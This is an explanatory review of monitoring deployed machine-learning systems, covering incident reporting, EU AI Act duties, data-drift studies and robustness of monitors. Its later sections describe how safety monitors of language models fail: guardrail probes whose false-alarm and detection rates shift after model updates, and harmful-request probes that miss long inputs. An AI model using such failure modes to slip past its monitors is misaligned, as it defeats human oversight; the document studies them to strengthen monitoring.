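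Rao and colleagues describe an immature system for sharing information. Participants asked what information should go up and down the chain, and under which circumstances. One didn't know where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes similar gaps. Developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers monitor this and pass it on, no central body receives reports of flaws, and the term "AI incident" still has no clear definition. Participants also noted that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that some companies have reasons to withhold unflattering facts.

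### Linking incidents to use

Even a complete set of incident reports would be hard to interpret without data on how much people use each system. Stein and colleagues therefore propose that governments help link three kinds of data: which products contain which models (integration), how people use those products, and what incidents follow. An invented example of three CV-screening products shows what each kind adds.

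| Product | Complaints of unfair rejection | CVs screened | Complaints per million CVs | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2,000,000 | 20 | First model |
| B | 12 | 100,000 | 120 | Second model |
| C | 9 | 75,000 | 120 | Second model |

Products B and C each draw six times as many complaints per CV screened as product A. A regulator that sees only the complaints would think A was the worst, so it also needs to know how many CVs each product screens. The integration data show that B and C run on the same model, so the fault may lie there, and one repair might fix both.

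Stein and colleagues hope that linked data will reveal what causes harm, but a link like this only suggests a possible cause. Applicants for the jobs that B and C handle might complain more often, or have an easier complaint form. To find out, someone would have to test the second model on CVs that differ only in, say, the applicant's name.

The paper lists data that governments could request first, such as the number of users, usage by sector and region, and what people use an application for. Companies could provide these data voluntarily, which is quicker to arrange, but the least cooperative companies would be missing. A legal duty avoids this problem if the government knows enough to ask for the right data. The paper is a position paper that reports no trial and leaves the effectiveness of different approaches to future work. The linking is also harder for models whose developers publish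 the weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them without a host that counts the requests.

### The duties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act legally requires parts of such a route for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the *provider*, and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records its publication in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The amendment took effect three days later.

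| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint overseers, monitor, keep logs, warn others | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 72 | Provider | Run a monitoring system based on a written plan | 2 August 2026, with a caveat |
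| 73 | Provider, sometimes deployer | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026, with a caveat |

The December 2027 date is for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and the August 2028 date is for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Both dates come from a recital in the amending text published by the Council of the EU (2026) and apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the recital does not change, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to them. But Section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is doubtful that any provider can owe either duty in practice.

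Under another recital, a provider that put a type and model of system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without additional obligations as long as the design stays unchanged. A system can drift without any change to its design, so this exempts the systems that have had the longest time to drift.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. RGPD's *Article 12* reproduces these purposes. For most systems, the Article doesn't list the fields to log, so the provider has to decide, for example, whether to log the units of a blood test.

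The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the rule closest to a reporting route. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, support those people, and monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay, and stop using it. After a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their own sector's governance rules.

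Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The minimum can be too short. An employer that judges a hiring model by whether recruits stay for a year, but keeps logs for only six months, would delete them before learning which recruits stayed.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The data can come from deployers or other sources. The provider's monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, which the Omnibus makes voluntary.

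**Incident reports.** A *serious incident* is a malfunction or other incident that leads directly or indirectly to one of the harms in the Act's definition, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* spells out. They are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

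| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider may submit an incomplete first report, but it must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, so an engineer who retrains the model too soon could break the law. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

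Suppose an employer discovers on 1 March 2028 that its hiring model has been rejecting women unlawfully. The employer must tell the provider at once and then the authority. The provider must report to the authority by 16 March, and if it reports that day, the authority must act by 23 March. If the employer can't reach the provider, the reporting duty passes to the employer. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider that doesn't answer within 24 hours counts as unreachable, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

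None of these deadlines covers the time before anyone becomes aware of the problem. If the model had been rejecting women for eight months before anyone noticed, everyone could still meet every deadline. Starting the clock at awareness also gives a provider an incentive not to look, which the duty to monitor actively in Article 72 has to counteract. A drift alarm by itself does not trigger a report under Article 73, because nobody has come to harm yet. The deployer's duty to warn of a risk applies earlier, but the deployer decides what counts as a risk.

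*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the threshold for a serious incident is also hard to apply uniformly. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for consultation on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Act had set 2 August 2025 as the date for the guidance.

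### The example of medical devices

Medicine has had routes for reporting faulty products for much longer. In the United Kingdom, the NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* tells health organisations to report concerns about an AI tool through their own risk-management process, directly to the developer, and to the Yellow Card system, run by the medicines and devices regulator. The developer is legally responsible for keeping a device safe after sale, and the organisation that uses it has to help. Because health organisations also report to the regulator, it can learn of a problem even if the developer ignores it.

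The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Health workers, patients and manufacturers can all submit them. According to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), each report includes details of the product, a description of the event, what happened to the patient, and who is reporting. A separate database records each device's unique identifier, model and version, which helps investigators find out whether several reports concern the same product. Reports about AI systems need the same precision, and should also include the time of the event, because the vendor may have replaced the model since then.

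Stein and colleagues think reporting systems have been at least partly effective, mainly where reports lead to action. The FDA can add a warning or take a drug off the market, and incident reporting in healthcare works best with standard corrective actions. They also note that transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. One possible reason is that reports do little without money for investigation and repair.

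A nurse can see when an infusion pump stops, but when a model fails to flag a patient who then gets worse, the nurse may never learn that a correct model would have raised the alarm. Such failures become visible only when somebody compares predictions with outcomes, so a reporting route for AI depends more on monitors than one for pumps does.

The EU AI Act avoids duplicating the existing reporting system for medical devices. When an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires a report under the Act only for breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries caused by the hospital's model would therefore be reported under the existing device rules.

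### What keeps reports from arriving

Reports can expose people's private data. According to work cited by Rao and colleagues, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and even timestamps can help a third party identify a user. Companies can reduce the risk by sharing counts and leaving the records with the deployer. Stein and colleagues also suggest anonymised analysis, or data that users have agreed to donate.

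But shared counts can still hide failures. Suppose each of the 40 hospitals withholds any count below five to protect its patients' privacy. Every hospital's count is below five, so none reports anything, and the vendor never learns of the 120 missed patients. Adding up the counts before applying the limit would solve this, but it needs an intermediary that all the hospitals trust.

Paperwork is another obstacle. A participant in NIST's workshops complained that organisations can take months to approve even a field study that is exempt from human-subjects rules. Extra reporting duties could take up the time of the same few people who look for faults. The EU rules partly reduce this burden by allowing an incomplete first report and by avoiding duplicate reports where another law already requires one. Software can also fill in the version, times and number of affected people from the logs,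 but it can't do the investigation, which is probably most of the work.

Many failures will still go unreported, because companies have little to gain from reporting and individuals may find it too much trouble. One response is to make reporting less risky. The Commission's template for the largest general-purpose models, whose providers have a separate reporting duty, makes clear that a report is no admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Another is to have two reporting routes and compare them to estimate how many incidents are missing. If deployers report 60 incidents to an authority, providers report 40, and 20 appear in both sets, the authority knows of 80. If the two groups report independently, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20 = 120, so about 40 are missing. In the EU, deployers have to tell providers about incidents, which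 increases the overlap, so the true number missing is probably higher.

Public incident databases are meant to fill the gap from outside. The OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT each support one, and Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each database uses its own criteria. A workshop participant objected that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. If journalists report 20% of chatbot failures and 2% of hospital software failures, equal numbers in a database would mean that hospital software had failed ten times as often as chatbots. A count might also rise only because interest in AI is growing.

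Stein and colleagues still consider public sources a cheap place for governments to start, and the databases have already helped researchers classify harms. This is a fair use because one well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure can happen. The databases are much less useful for finding drift. If a lender's model gradually starts turning down 2% more good applicants, journalists have no event to report, and no single applicant can tell that anything has changed.

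## Do changes in the data predict failures?

The argument about worlds A and B proves that a model can fail while its inputs look normal, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Operators would like to know what share of data alerts come with a fall in performance, and what share of falls come with an alert. To estimate either share, researchers have to measure the data and the performance of the same system over the same period.

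### When the data changed and performance fell

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a neural network to predict whether a patient on a general medicine ward would die in hospital within two weeks. Their monitor applied MMD to the model's predictions, so it needed no labels. For example, it compared patients at academic and community hospitals, and patients before and after a change in laboratory tests.

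They measured performance mainly by *AUROC* and *AUPRC*. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen patient who survives, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUPRC is roughly the PPV averaged over all possible cut-offs for flagging patients.

Where the monitor detected a shift, AUROC, AUPRC or both were lower on the new data. At one hospital, for instance, the numbers of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed, and AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. Each fall is hard to match to its cause because the paper dates the BNP change to 2015 and the D-dimer change to 2018 in one passage but implies the reverse in another.

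The criterion for harm, a drop in "AUROC, AUPRC or both", is also easy to meet. When a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic ones, its AUROC for patients under 65 rose by 0.07 while its AUPRC fell by 0.26. AUPRC can fall just because deaths are rarer in the new group, since more of the flagged patients then survive. Part of the reported harm may therefore come from a difference in death rates.

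*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a similar pattern for a model that checks feeding tubes on X-rays. The developers tested it on images from a different manufacturer's equipment, a different age group or a different department. Each time, a KS test detected drift and the AUROC fell. But they created these shifts by splitting their images into groups, and a hospital's patients rarely change so completely or so suddenly.

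The closest thing to a base rate comes from a review of 86 radiology algorithms, summarized in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. On data from outside the original setting, 81% of the algorithms were less accurate, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUROC. An operator who moves a model to a new hospital should therefore expect it to get worse, whether or not a monitor raises an alarm. The review provides little evidence about how a model will perform in an ordinary month at its original hospital.

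### When the data changed and performance held

In an earlier study of chest X-rays, a monitor detected a change in the data without a visible fall in the model's performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 images from 2016 to 2020 from a hospital system near Toronto, and a model that looked for 14 findings. Their monitor applied MMD to a compressed version of each image together with the model's outputs. It raised an alarm some time after the first wave of COVID-19 arrived, but the average AUROC hardly changed.

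Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift, so hospitals should monitor the data as well. Someone who wants to measure errors would call an alarm false if the data had changed but performance had not. The results fit both views, and the choice between them depends on whether an alarm is meant to signal a change in the data or a failure.

Performance may also have fallen in ways the AUROC couldn't show. The 14 findings didn't include COVID-19, so missing the new disease wouldn't have lowered a model's score. The software that extracted the labels from radiologists' reports may have made more mistakes on reports about an unfamiliar illness. Averages can also hide changes in individual findings. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites in another experiment, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more.

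However, those individual scores are noisy. In a window of 500 images, a finding that occurs in 5% of them has 25 positive cases, and the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.80 runs from about 0.69 to 0.91. When performance seems to have held, there were often too few cases to detect a moderate fall. Nguyen and colleagues' death-risk model, which hardly got worse during the pandemic, is better evidence that a large change in patients can be harmless.

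Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, explain how an alarm can be correct about the data and still irrelevant to the model. They studied two chest X-ray networks that first turn each image into a representation h, a list of 1,024 numbers. The last layer then computes the outputs as

z = Wh + b,

where W and b are fixed. If a change δ in the representation satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, and every output stays the same. The networks have only 18 outputs, 7 of them inactive, so the representation can move in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any prediction.

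Badea and colleagues moved the representations of 2,000 images in such directions, using three sizes of shift for each network. An MMD monitor on the representation raised an alarm all six times, although no output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A monitor on the outputs correctly raised no alarm.

They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as more blur, higher contrast or a slight rotation. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. With unaltered images, each monitor raised an alarm in one or two of 30 tests per network, so chance explains few of the alarms on altered images. In a typical case, about 87% of the change in the representation (measured by squared length) had no effect on the five outputs they studied.

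They also tested whether the size of a signal could predict the harm. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, which is 0 for a perfect forecast. For each signal, they learned its relation to the rise in Brier score from nine kinds of alteration on one network, then used that relation to predict the rise for the tenth kind on the other network. A baseline that ignored the signal and guessed the average rise had an error of 0.0148. Using the shift in the average output probability reduced the error to 0.0068, while the two representation signals did no better than the baseline.

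The order reversed for other measures, so this isn't a clear win for output monitoring. In predicting losses of AUROC, the representation's MMD had 43% less error than the baseline, while the shift in average probability had 63% more. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a model that doubles everyone's estimated risk keeps its AUROC even though it flags many more people. The Brier score is also calculated directly from the output probabilities, which gives them an advantage on that measure. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of failure matters before choosing a signal to predict it.

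*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) had already proposed monitoring what the model does with its inputs, by counting cases where the classifier is unsure. On ten datasets, six of them with artificial drift, this method gave significantly fewer false alarms than monitoring the features. The 2026 results support this approach for probability errors, but not in general.

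### When performance fell and the data looked the same

Leest and colleagues cite practitioners who report that some failures come without any detectable shift. The best-known attempt to measure this is Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets, which made 128 pairs. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date t₀ and tested it on data from dT days later. They tracked the ratio

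E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A ratio of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training.

Performance fell in 91% of the pairs, although Vela and colleagues had chosen datasets with no abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted. In one example, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then rapidly got worse, while a linear model on the same data stayed accurate. A monitor that checks only the inputs would give the same signal for both models, so it would be wrong about one of them. The errors of models predicting flight delays and patients' waiting times rose and fell once a year, even though plots of the data showed no seasonal pattern.

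These cases occurred naturally, but the 91% is not an estimate of how often models fail without a visible change in the data. Vela and colleagues ran no formal drift test, and "no abrupt changes" does not rule out slow ones. Some of the models that deteriorated were predicting quantities that grew steadily, and comparing later data with the training year would probably have revealed that growth. Vela and colleagues also don't define how large a rise in error counts as a decline.

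The choice of datasets weakens the figure further. Fifteen of the 32 datasets come from US airports and eleven are share prices. Storms delay flights at many airports at once, and share prices tend to move together, so the 128 pairs provide much less evidence than 128 independent pairs would. The squared error for a share price can also grow just because the price does. If a price doubles and the model is still off by 2%, its squared error is four times as large. Unless the researchers rescaled the prices, which they don't mention, some of the "ageing" may just reflect rising prices.

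Most later studies have introduced changes artificially, so they know what changed and when. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) took seven real data streams, shuffled them to remove any natural drift, and introduced one change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each stream and type of change, and ranked 14 detectors by how well their alarms matched the change. The table shows average ranks (1 is best) on sudden changes for a monitor that reads only the features and one that tracks the model's errors.

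| Planted change | ABCD(X), features only | SEED, errors |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the features is scrambled | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Cases above the median of one feature disappear | 12.7 | 4.4 |
| One class becomes rarer | 13.1 | 3.9 |
| One class gets the label of another | 13.1 | 1.1 |

The last row is a pure concept shift, which a features-only monitor cannot detect. The result in the second row is more surprising because that change is entirely visible in the inputs. Cerqueira and colleagues write that monitors without labels do better on changes to the features, but for ABCD(X) this holds only when the features are scrambled. A likely reason is that the missing values affect one feature directly, and a monitor that tracks many features at once can miss that.

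The ranking favours error monitors because they received every label immediately. If labels had taken 90 days to arrive, SEED would have been much too late in most streams. The ranking also penalises error monitors for missing harmless changes, because the benchmark counts an alarm as correct if the data changed, whether or not the model got worse. For these reasons, the benchmark can't estimate either of the proportions that an operator wants.

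### How the design of a study affects its answer

Whether a monitor detects a shift can depend on the time window it uses. When Subasri and colleagues compared all their pandemic patients with earlier ones, the monitor detected no shift. When they used a rolling 14-day window, it detected one in April 2020, during the first lockdown. Researchers who made only the first comparison would have classed any fall in performance that month as a failure without a detectable change in the data.

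Short windows require many more tests, which produce more false alarms. Subasri and colleagues simulated live use with daily tests for 18 months. If nothing had changed, these tests would have produced on average about 27 false alarms at the 5% level, or five or six at the 1% level they chose for updating the model. The April 2020 alarm is unlikely to be false because it coincided with the lockdown, but an isolated alarm in an ordinary month would deserve less trust.

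Sample size matters as much. Kore and colleagues replaced part of a batch of X-rays with images of one kind of patient to see when their monitor would react. With 4,000 images, about a month's worth for that hospital system, the monitor detected extra men once their images had replaced 40% of the batch. With 500 images, it never detected them. Its sensitivity also varied with age. It reacted when images of patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the batch, but images of patients over 65 had to replace 30%.

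A hospital can detect a change in who its patients are much better from their records. If half the patients are normally men, replacing 40% of a batch with men raises their share to 70%, which is obvious from a count of 500 records. When an image monitor misses such a change, it may be because images are a poor way to detect it.

Another problem is tuning on the test data. Subasri and colleagues tried many settings for their monitor and for retraining the model after an alarm, and report the best ones without describing a separate period for choosing them. They report that updating the model after alarms raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model must have scored at most 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.75 to 0.87 they report for the main groups of diagnoses,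 or with the stable performance that Nguyen and colleagues found for a similar model. Without the AUROC of each model, the gain is weak evidence that the alarms predicted a collapse in performance.

Cerqueira and colleagues warn that researchers often tune detectors on the same dataset they use to evaluate them. In their own benchmark, they chose each detector's settings on six streams and tested it on the seventh. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, also criticize the field's loose protocols and inconsistent metrics.

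Publication bias probably skews the evidence too, by an unknown amount, because a hospital has little reason to write a paper about a monitor that produced a year of pointless alarms. Badea and colleagues reduced this problem by writing down their plan before they measured any effects of the altered images. They disclose that both of their networks fell short of the plan's required AUROC of 0.75. Two further networks, which met a lower threshold and reached about 0.77, showed the same gap between alarms and harm. But all their changes were simulated, and none of the studies followed a representative group of deployed systems, so how often each outcome occurs in practice is still unknown.

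### When to act on a data alert

Even without those frequencies, an operator can estimate how informative a data alert is under different assumptions. Suppose that over 100 weeks a monitor detects 80% of changes in the data, harmful or not, and gives a false alarm in 5% of the weeks without a change.

| Kind of week | Weeks | Weeks with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful change | 5 | 4 |
| Harmless change | 35 | 28 |
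| No change | 60 | 3 |

Of the 35 alerts, 4 (11%) come with a failure. An alert therefore raises the probability of a failure from 5% to 11%, but retraining or switching off the model each time would be a mistake in eight cases out of nine. If a monitor on the outputs caught the same failures and reacted to only 14 of the harmless changes, 19% of its alerts would come with a failure, which still wouldn't justify acting without a further check.

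Some alerts do justify immediate action. If the team traces an alert to a fault in the data, as with Cloudflare's duplicated features or the lactate values in the wrong units, it should repair the feed at once, because the inputs are wrong whatever the error rate. If the alert shows that the model is being used in conditions it wasn't tested in, such as at a new hospital or with a new make of scanner, the team should withhold the outputs or attach a warning until someone has checked them, because accuracy is likely enough to fall, judging by the 86 radiology algorithms. And if the outputs have changed so much that people are already being treated differently, the operator may not be able to wait for labels.

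Most other alerts should prompt a labelled audit. Badea and colleagues recommend that when the representation has changed but the outputs haven't, the team should check the equipment, the image processing and the source of the data, and leave the model in place. They would recalibrate the model or return to an earlier version only with evidence from the outputs, delayed labels or a rule agreed beforehand.

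A first audit can be small if its purpose is to catch a serious failure. Suppose the normal error rate is 5%, and the team labels 60 random cases after an alert and treats seven or more errors as a failure. This audit would give a false alarm about 3% of the time if the error rate hasn't changed, and would detect a jump to 15% about 82% of the time. It would usually miss a rise to 7%, which takes the 1,200 labels of a full audit to detect. In the example above, auditing 60 cases after each alert takes 2,100 labels over the 100 weeks, compared with 6,000 for auditing 60 cases every week.

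The alert should also influence which cases the team labels. Kore and colleagues note that an audit with fixed quotas can go out of date. Suppose a hospital labels 90 men and 10 women each month because that used to be its patient mix, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The audit shows an error rate of 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the audit still shows 9.2% until somebody changes the quotas. A monitor on patients' sex would detect the change in mix within days.

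One of the five failures in the table came in a week without an alert, so an operator who labels cases only after alerts would never look for it. Labeling a few randomly chosen cases every week and tracking the results on a CUSUM chart would eventually reveal such a failure if it lasted.

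## Do monitors keep working when conditions change?

The 100-week example assumed that the monitor's detection rate stayed at 80% and its false alarm rate at 5%, but either rate can change. Engineers use past data to choose a monitor's threshold, its reference data and often its whole design, so a shift that harms a model can also disable the monitor that should detect it.

### Thresholds set on old data

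Suppose a monitor gives each case a score, and the scores of normal cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If a software update raises every score by 1, the monitor flags 9% of normal cases. If the update lowers every score by 1, the monitor flags only 0.04% of them and misses many failures it used to catch. Neither update changes how the cases rank against each other, so the AUROC stays the same.

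Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect in *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. Then they replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 such comparisons, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. It fell by more than half in one comparison, where the share of harmful prompts detected also fell, from 74% to 37%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

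Eight of the ten rises were in the first nine comparisons, most of which replaced a raw model with a version trained to follow instructions. That is a bigger update than most. Only three of the other nine comparisons showed a large change, but those nine also used different input formats, so the size of the update may not explain the difference.

A team can find this fault without new labels by storing the harmless prompts used to set the threshold and scoring them again after each update. In the first group of comparisons, such a check flagged 92% of the damaged probes and passed 90% of the others, while a rule based on AUROC flagged 2% of the damaged probes. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false alarm rate back to within 4% of its target. But the stored prompts have to resemble what users currently write, and the probe may still miss too many harmful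 prompts after the reset.

Some updates also damage the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on two small language models in 2,520 combinations of probe and update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1–3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the model still contained the relevant information but represented it differently.

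Duan also reports that realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 damaged probes in one test, though recovering half the lost AUROC was enough to count as a repair. One version of realignment that Shire and Kim tried preserved the AUROC but left the false alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 every time. A team that realigns a probe therefore still has to check its threshold.

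### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Many out-of-distribution detectors reuse the classifier they are meant to protect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this can't work reliably. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only what separates the two. If an aeroplane has some features typical of dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a dog. Its confidence measures how easy it is to choose between the known classes, not whether the input belongs to any of them.

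In tests on 14 image classifiers, confidence-based detectors missed an average of over 60% of unfamiliar images when their thresholds were set to pass 95% of normal ones. With a text classifier that was 96% accurate on its own kind of data, the detectors missed at least 92% of the texts from two other datasets. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs a day, 10 of them unfamiliar, a detector that performed as it did on the images would flag about 500 normal inputs and 4 unfamiliar ones.

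Detectors that measure distance in the classifier's features miss differences that the classifier has not learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether such a detector could pick out dogs. Its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

The usual remedies only partly helped. Combining confidence with distance didn't consistently beat either alone. Larger models did better, but even the largest produced such similar features for some familiar and unfamiliar images that no detector based on those features could separate them. Adding a "none of these" class worked only for objects similar to the examples used in training. Training the model to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers improved detection of most new classes, but lowered its accuracy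 on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

*GradPCA* (2025) proves that every detector does no better than guessing on some shift. This is because the new inputs could all come from the region that the detector accepts. Like the argument about worlds A and B, the result covers the worst case and doesn't show how often it occurs.

Faulty tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The 60% miss rate is therefore specific to Li and colleagues' test sets, but their explanation of why confident mistakes occur applies more widely. A detector like this is useful as an extra alarm, but when it raises no alarm, that is weak evidence that the inputs are familiar.

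### Probes on longer and different inputs

Probes trained on one kind of text can fail on another. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes probes that were over 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points of accuracy on other datasets.

Input length alone can cause such a failure. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting harmful cybersecurity requests. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on short and very long ones. The table compares some of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

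| Monitor | Harmful requests missed, short inputs | Harmful requests missed, long inputs | False alarms, short inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all words | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how to weight the words | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses only the highest word scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
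| Probe that uses the highest average over ten words | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The probes look similar on short inputs, so a team that tested only short inputs could have chosen any of them. The failures on long inputs come from how each probe combines its scores for individual words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words). A 200-word request makes up 0.02% of a 900,000-word input, so it hardly changes the average score. Taking the highest score avoids this but gives every ordinary word a chance to cause a false alarm. If that chance is one in 500,000, a 900,000-word input will cause a false alarm 83% of the time. Averaging over ten neighbouring words reduces the effect of a single odd word while keeping a short request detectable.

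Kramár and colleagues selected the ten-word design after comparing results on these test sets, so it may do worse on new data. They also made the long inputs artificially, by surrounding requests with computer code. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

### Logs that change or go missing

A monitor also depends on its records, and broken logging can make the metrics look better. Suppose the hospital counts missed deteriorations by matching the model's scores with intensive care admissions. If the intensive care unit changes the format of its patient numbers and half the admissions no longer match, recorded misses fall by half. If the log stops altogether, an alarm for too many errors will never sound.

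The hospital therefore needs alarms for too few records and for a fall in the share that match. It can also insert an hourly test record that should set off an alarm, and have separate software notify someone if the alarm doesn't arrive.

Missing information can also keep a judge model from catching errors. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge flagged a faulty answer only after it also received the source passages. The judge will keep returning verdicts in the usual format even if a software update drops those passages from the log.

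Sometimes a monitor detects a fault but the finding gets lost. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its judge model noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 test conversations, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed didn't read the notes and passed all 220. In a batch of 100 conversations, that software flagged none of the 23 defects that human review confirmed. The numbers come from generated conversations with one product, so they won't apply elsewhere, but the same mistake can occur in any system where one program writes the verdict and another acts on it.

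### Correcting a measured failure rate

Even with complete logs, the share of cases a monitor flags is not the share that fail. Let p be the true failure rate, s the monitor's sensitivity (the share of failures it flags) and q its false-positive rate (the share of normal cases it flags). The overall flag rate is

f = s × p + q × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (f − q) / (s − q).

The formula goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. Suppose a monitor flags 8% of all cases, including 80% of failures (s) and 5% of normal cases (q). The corrected failure rate is (8 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 4%. Out of 10,000 cases, 400 are failures, of which the monitor flags 320, and 9,600 are normal, of which it flags 480.

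The accuracy of the correction depends on the error rates used in it. If q has risen to 7% since the team measured it, the true failure rate is 1/73, or about 1.4%, and the team is reporting almost three times the true rate. If instead s has fallen to 50%, the true rate is 3/45, or 6.7%. The team can't tell which situation it is in from the flag rate alone, because the flag rate is 8% in all three.

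A small calibration sample causes a similar problem even without drift. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier with 3 false positives in 94 checked cases, so its true false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%. In the example above, varying the false-positive rate across that range would move the corrected failure rate from about 9% to below zero. The paper's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty. However, the correction also assumes that the error rates hold for pairs of human-written reviews, and the calibration sample contained no such pairs.

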